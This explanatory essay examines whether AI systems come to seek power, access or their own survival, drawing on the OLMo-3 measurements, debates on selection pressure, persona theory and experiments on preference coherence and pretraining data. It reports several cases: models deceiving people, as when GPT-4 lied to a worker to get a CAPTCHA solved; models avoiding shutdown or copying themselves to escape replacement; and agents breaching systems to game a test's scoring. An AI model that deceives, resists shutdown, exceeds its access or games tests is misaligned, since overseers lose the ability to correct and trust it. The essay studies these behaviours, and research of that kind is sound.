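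Some apparent cases of a system seeking knowledge it doesn't need have a simpler explanation than a drive. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten example conversations in which the computer was given a sum that contained two unknown numbers and asked the user for their values. When they gave Gopher 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It was probably following the pattern of the examples, and nobody had rewarded it for asking.

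### A devaluation test for AI

We could test whether an AI system keeps seeking access after it stops being useful, much as Adams and Dickinson tested their rats. Developers would train one copy of a system on tasks where administrator access often helps, and another copy on similar tasks where it never does. They would then give both copies a job they already had everything they needed to do, tell them that access was now useless and that asking for it would lose them points, and see which copy asked more often.

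If the copy that had benefited from access asked more often, that would be evidence of a learned value. As in the tests on people, the experimenters would have to check that the copy had understood the instructions and wasn't planning to keep the access for later. The difference should also hold when the wording changes, since wording affected the results of Palisade Research's shutdown tests.

### What happened to OLMo-3

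The available measurements of language models test something looser. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from different stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers. It finally went through reinforcement learning on problems with answers a program could check, in areas such as mathematics and coding.

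The researchers gave 16 copies of the model the same 76 prompts. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying itself, deceiving people, or only appearing to share their aims. The *instrumental rate* is the share of answers that scored at least 0.5.

| Stage of training | Answers counted, out of 76 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
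|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning preferences | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rise from 25.0% to 46.1% overstates the effect of early reinforcement learning. Ten of the sixteen additional answers appeared while the model was learning preferences, before reinforcement learning began. The other six may be partly due to chance, since the rate was much lower at the steps just before and after the peak. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at step 200.

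The later fall is more convincing. At the start, 19 answers counted. When the final model answered the same prompts, 13 of those 19 no longer counted, and only three new ones did. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% after it was trained to imitate examples to 22.4% at the end, but the researchers didn't test the stages in between.

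Even so, the fall may mean only that the model became less likely to write such things down, not that it lost a desire. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), so a model that had learned to reason for longer could have run out of space before describing what it would do.

Some prompts also practically ask for the behaviour. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, and asks what it would do about them, including steps that people might not notice. A model that suggests a secret step may be planning, repeating something it learned in training, or doing what the prompt seems to ask for. The test also has no case where the means is useless, which would show whether the model still pursues it.

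He and colleagues had created the 76 prompts for *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* in 2025, to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. This is hard to tell by comparing finished models, because they usually also differ in size, data and safety training. Following one model through its training avoids much of that problem, but the result may apply only to that model's family.

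The OLMo-3 results are good evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always produces more of this behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about systems that earn rewards by running businesses or breaking into computers. Money and access rarely help anyone solve a mathematics problem, so OLMo-3's training created little pressure to value them. The maze agent needed a key for every reward, and it did learn to value keys. Both results fit the idea that the tasks matter more than the amount of training, but a small game and a chatbot differ in too many ways for this comparison to confirm it.

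### Competition between developers

Developers shape AI systems by training them and also by choosing which finished models to sell and build on. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that these choices amount to natural selection, which needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, and developers base new models on old ones. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), rival companies also imitate the most successful models.

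Hendrycks expects this process to favour *selfish* systems, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense. Suppose a company can easily switch off one AI system but relies on another so heavily in its daily work that switching it off would be very disruptive. The second is more likely to remain in use and become the basis for later systems, even if it has no wish to survive. Similarly, a system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it may earn its owner more.

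He calls this *fitness convergence*, in contrast to instrumental convergence. Systems would come to act alike because certain behaviour spreads, whether or not their goals give them a reason for it. But he doesn't think selection always favours seeking power. A system that hoards resources may do worse than one that gives some up to create similar systems, which can then help each other.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry, who made the charge of projection, and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development probably meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient breeds by preventing aggressive dogs from having puppies. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness when it is *blind*, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. AI developers do choose, so Boudry and Friederich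 compare today's AI systems to domesticated animals.

Whether a domesticated system is safe depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selection by people doesn't favour selfishness by default.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that developers choose what keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would choose freely. If one company removes a selfish but profitable trait, another may keep it. Once people depend on a system, they may no longer be able to replace it.

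The disagreement depends on how quickly developers remove AI systems that are hard to switch off. Suppose 1% of systems are hard to switch off. In each round, owners stop using 30% of the ordinary systems but only 20% of the hard ones, and developers replace the lost systems with copies of the survivors. The ratio of hard systems to ordinary ones then grows by 0.8/0.7, or about 14%, per round, and the hard ones are the majority after 35 rounds. Now suppose developers also test the remaining hard systems and remove 15% of them each round. Then 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of the hard systems survive each round, compared with 70% of the ordinary ones, so the hard systems slowly disappear. Developers need to remove more than 12.5% per round for the hard systems to decline.

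Boudry and Friederich think that customers and regulators can apply such pressure even in a competitive market. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and governments enforced standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline.

But a system gradually making itself difficult to replace is much harder to notice than a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI systems are more opaque than aircraft, but reply that people bred plants and animals successfully for centuries without understanding genetics. They add that this breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Breeders can select against a trait without understanding its cause, but only if they notice the trait.

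An intelligent system might also hide its selfishness from the people who test it. Boudry and Friederich call this explanation nearly circular, because a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but the danger remains, because a test that misses a harmful trait lets it spread even if no system is hiding anything. A planner might also hide its intentions for an ordinary goal, such as finishing its task. This would be a case of instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave out of their paper.

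They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. Success would then be measured by the number of surviving copies instead of a score that developers chose. More resources would nearly always help increase that number, just as they help increase the number of descendants.

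## Do models trained on human text take on human wants?

A language model could come to want money or power by copying people, even if it never competed to survive or worked out that such things are useful. Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and the people who wrote that text wanted money, rank and knowledge.

A model that continues a story well has to keep track of what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a story completed by a version of Claude that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can't reliably predict a story like this unless it somehow represents David's ambition.

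According to Marks and colleagues, this first stage of training teaches the model to play a huge range of characters, and later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. The assistant keeps some odd human traits. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

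Human wants could carry over in the same way. Claude learned from text written by people whose ancestors fought for rank, although it has no such ancestors itself. So AI systems could have a drive for dominance even though, as Zador and LeCun point out, they never went through natural selection. If a chatbot seeks money because it copies the doctor, the missionary and the gambler, its behaviour adds no further evidence that money is useful.

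Later training can also change the character by accident. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would write such code. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance that the assistant is a saboteur, and that a saboteur writes insecure code half the time while an honest programmer does so 1% of the time. One example of insecure code raises the chance of a saboteur to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the chance would hardly change. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested did in fact stay well behaved in other situations. Training doesn't actually do this calculation, but the example shows how training on a narrow task could give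 a model a whole set of wants.

### Saying, playing and doing

A model that writes "I would like more power" may only be describing a want that people often have, or playing a character who has it. Or it may act on that want consistently across settings, for example by asking for control of the budget when it runs a simulated office.

| | What the model does | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
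| Describes the want | Says in an interview that it would like the budget, but doesn't ask for it at work | Different wording of the question |
| Plays a character with the want | Asks for the budget when the prompt makes it an ambitious executive | A prompt that makes it a contented clerk |
| Acts on the want steadily | Asks for the budget in many roles and tasks, even when nobody mentions it | Perhaps further training |

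Steady requests could still come from planning if the budget helps with every task, so an experimenter would also need a devaluation test.

The early tests covered only the first two rows. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues measured the desire for power that models stated when questioned. Researchers still use such tests. *Cortex* (2026) describes one in which a judge scores an answer from 1, for clearly rejecting power, to 4, for clearly wanting it. The judge is instructed to consider whether the answer shows a desire for power *or* acknowledges the value of having it, but a person can acknowledge the value of power without wanting any.

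In the 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark, models play text-based games. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark measures a player's power by adding up physical energy, money, social influence and effects on other people's well-being, then averaging the total over several games. It measures choices rather than opinions. But the player is a character in a story and earns points for reaching the game's goals, so a model that collects money because the plot requires it gets the same power score as one that likes money.

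Newer models vary in their behavior. OLMo-3 wrote less about seizing control by the end of its training, while OpenAI agents went beyond writing and attacked Hugging Face. But the agents apparently did so to learn how a test was scored, which looks more like planning for a task than acting on a desire copied from humans.

### Do the answers fit together?

If a model were just repeating scraps of opinion, its preferences should often contradict each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models repeatedly chose which of two outcomes they preferred. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, so that

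chance of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability. If *x* has a value of 1, *y* has a value of 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

These values predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce such a circle a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued some situations by how likely those situations were to lead to a good outcome, so their stated preferences partly followed a pattern of means and ends.

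Some of the models' preferences look distinctly human. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, it discounted the later sum along roughly the same curve as people do. GPT-4o has no expenses, so copying is a more plausible explanation than planning. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much of the same text. If so, the models share preferences in the way that people share an inherited appetite.

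Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are this coherent. If a model prefers a drug that eases a disease to a new museum, it should also prefer a drug that cures the disease to the museum. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one.

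| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was not the most consistent. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Still, most of these models failed at least a third of the comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with a settled set of values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that models' preferences between countries shift with the setting in which developers use them, as we would expect if the setting affects which character a model plays.

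### Will a model work for what it prefers?

People try harder for things they want. The patients who hung from a gymnasium bar held on much longer for five dollars. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar effect in seven models. They first had each model choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. They used some of these choices to rank the outcomes, and could predict about 94% of the model's remaining choices from the ranking.

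Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the first version won |
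|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| A "world-class" role against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and no model did reliably better on any of the four tasks when working for an outcome it preferred. The models were capable of better work, since asking them to try hard usually produced it. So these models had consistent preferences when asked, but those preferences didn't motivate them to do better work.

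The experiment's outcomes concerned other people, animals and government policies, not money or power for the model itself. A model might also treat a promise from an imaginary sponsor as fiction. The experiment is good evidence against inferring motives from stated preferences, but it can't rule out that a model would act to get administrator access or avoid shutdown.

### Changing what the text says about AI

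The best evidence that text shapes such behaviour comes from experiments that change the training text. Hua and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues describe, trained a model on documents saying that it adds certain notes to its code only when it is being tested. The model then added the notes when it was told, or could infer, that this was a test.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one of these models and well in the documents for the other.

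The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. The bad option would usually help an AI system pursue many possible goals, for instance by gaining it resources or preventing its shutdown. The questions fell into two groups, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first group but not the second.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, other situations |
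|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between two options would make the bad choice half the time, so the 51% doesn't show a strong preference for power. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect than those about bad behaviour, and only their effect carried over to the other situations.

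Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as assistants in the same way. When a prompt also encouraged good behaviour, the model first trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one first trained on text about well-behaved AI. Even the model first trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up behaving better than the one first trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily correct behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

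They trained each version only once, and the models were too small to carry out long tasks. The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which is closer to playing a character than to acting on a want. The experiment also changed what the text said about AI, not what it said about people. To test whether models inherit human greed, researchers would have to change how the text describes misers, tycoons and tyrants.

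### Lessons from a chimp

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language. Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sequences of signs were mostly repeated demands for food.

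Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI *scheming*, the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, is repeating these mistakes. They say the research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. They don't claim that scheming is impossible.

In their most famous example, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and falsely told the worker that it had impaired vision. But the researchers had suggested hiring someone, and according to Quanta Magazine they had also given the model a false name and a credit card. The model does seem to have come up with the lie on its own, and imitation explains it well, since people with poor vision often complain online about these puzzles.

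Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about models that avoid shutdown. If a prompt includes instructions both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, the model has to disobey one of them. They suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert but also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers equally often in both cases, its behavior in the shutdown test reflects confusion about instructions rather than a wish to survive.

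This is a good control, but it wouldn't settle every case. In another experiment, researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, and it copied itself to another server when it learned that a different system would replace it. Humans gave it that goal, and documents explained how it could copy itself, so Quanta Magazine is imprecise in saying that a human told it to care about shutdown. The chatbot may have been acting out a familiar story, but it also did what Russell's coffee robot would do.

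Some researchers who build such tests accept much of the criticism and agree that controls are needed to find out how often a model would misbehave on its own. But they argue that a single example is enough to show that safety training has not always worked. They also defend talking about what a model "wants", at least when they mean the character it plays.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. The comparison is fair for a model that plays a gangster in one test. It works less well for the assistant, because the model plays that character in nearly every conversation, and an actor who never stopped playing a character would be about as dangerous as the character. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a model with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

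### Would copied wants be milder?

A planner whose goal can always use more resources has no obvious point at which to stop acquiring them, whereas a model that has copied a human want should stop roughly where the character it is imitating would. Most people who want a higher salary don't want to own the company, and what they write often expresses contempt for greed and bullying. A model that copied their ambitions from that text might copy their scruples too.

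Mazeika and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Models of all sizes moderately preferred outcomes that would give an AI system power without force. Larger models mostly disliked power gained by force, although a few capable ones did not. But Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason for caution here too. If models don't work harder for things they say they like, they may not avoid force just because they say they dislike it. However, the models did worse work for harmful causes, so at least some of their objections affected what they did. Zhou and Ackerman had deliberately picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject.

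A model's wants can be mild on average even if it sometimes plays a character with extreme wants. Suppose it plays a power-hungry character in one conversation in a thousand. Over a thousand separate conversations, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Human text contains many such characters, and they may be especially common in text about AI. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example of a goal that leads an AI system to take over the world.

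A mild want can also lead to an extreme plan. A character who only wants to do a good job may still work out that more access would help, and then have the usual reasons to seek power. Scruples copied from human text are more likely to stop it if they fit the situation. Tice and colleagues trained a model on text with most discussion of AI removed. That text still included a great deal about human decency, but the model made the bad choice in 22% of the situations that the invented documents didn't cover. The figure was 6% for the model also trained on accounts of AI systems resisting such temptations.
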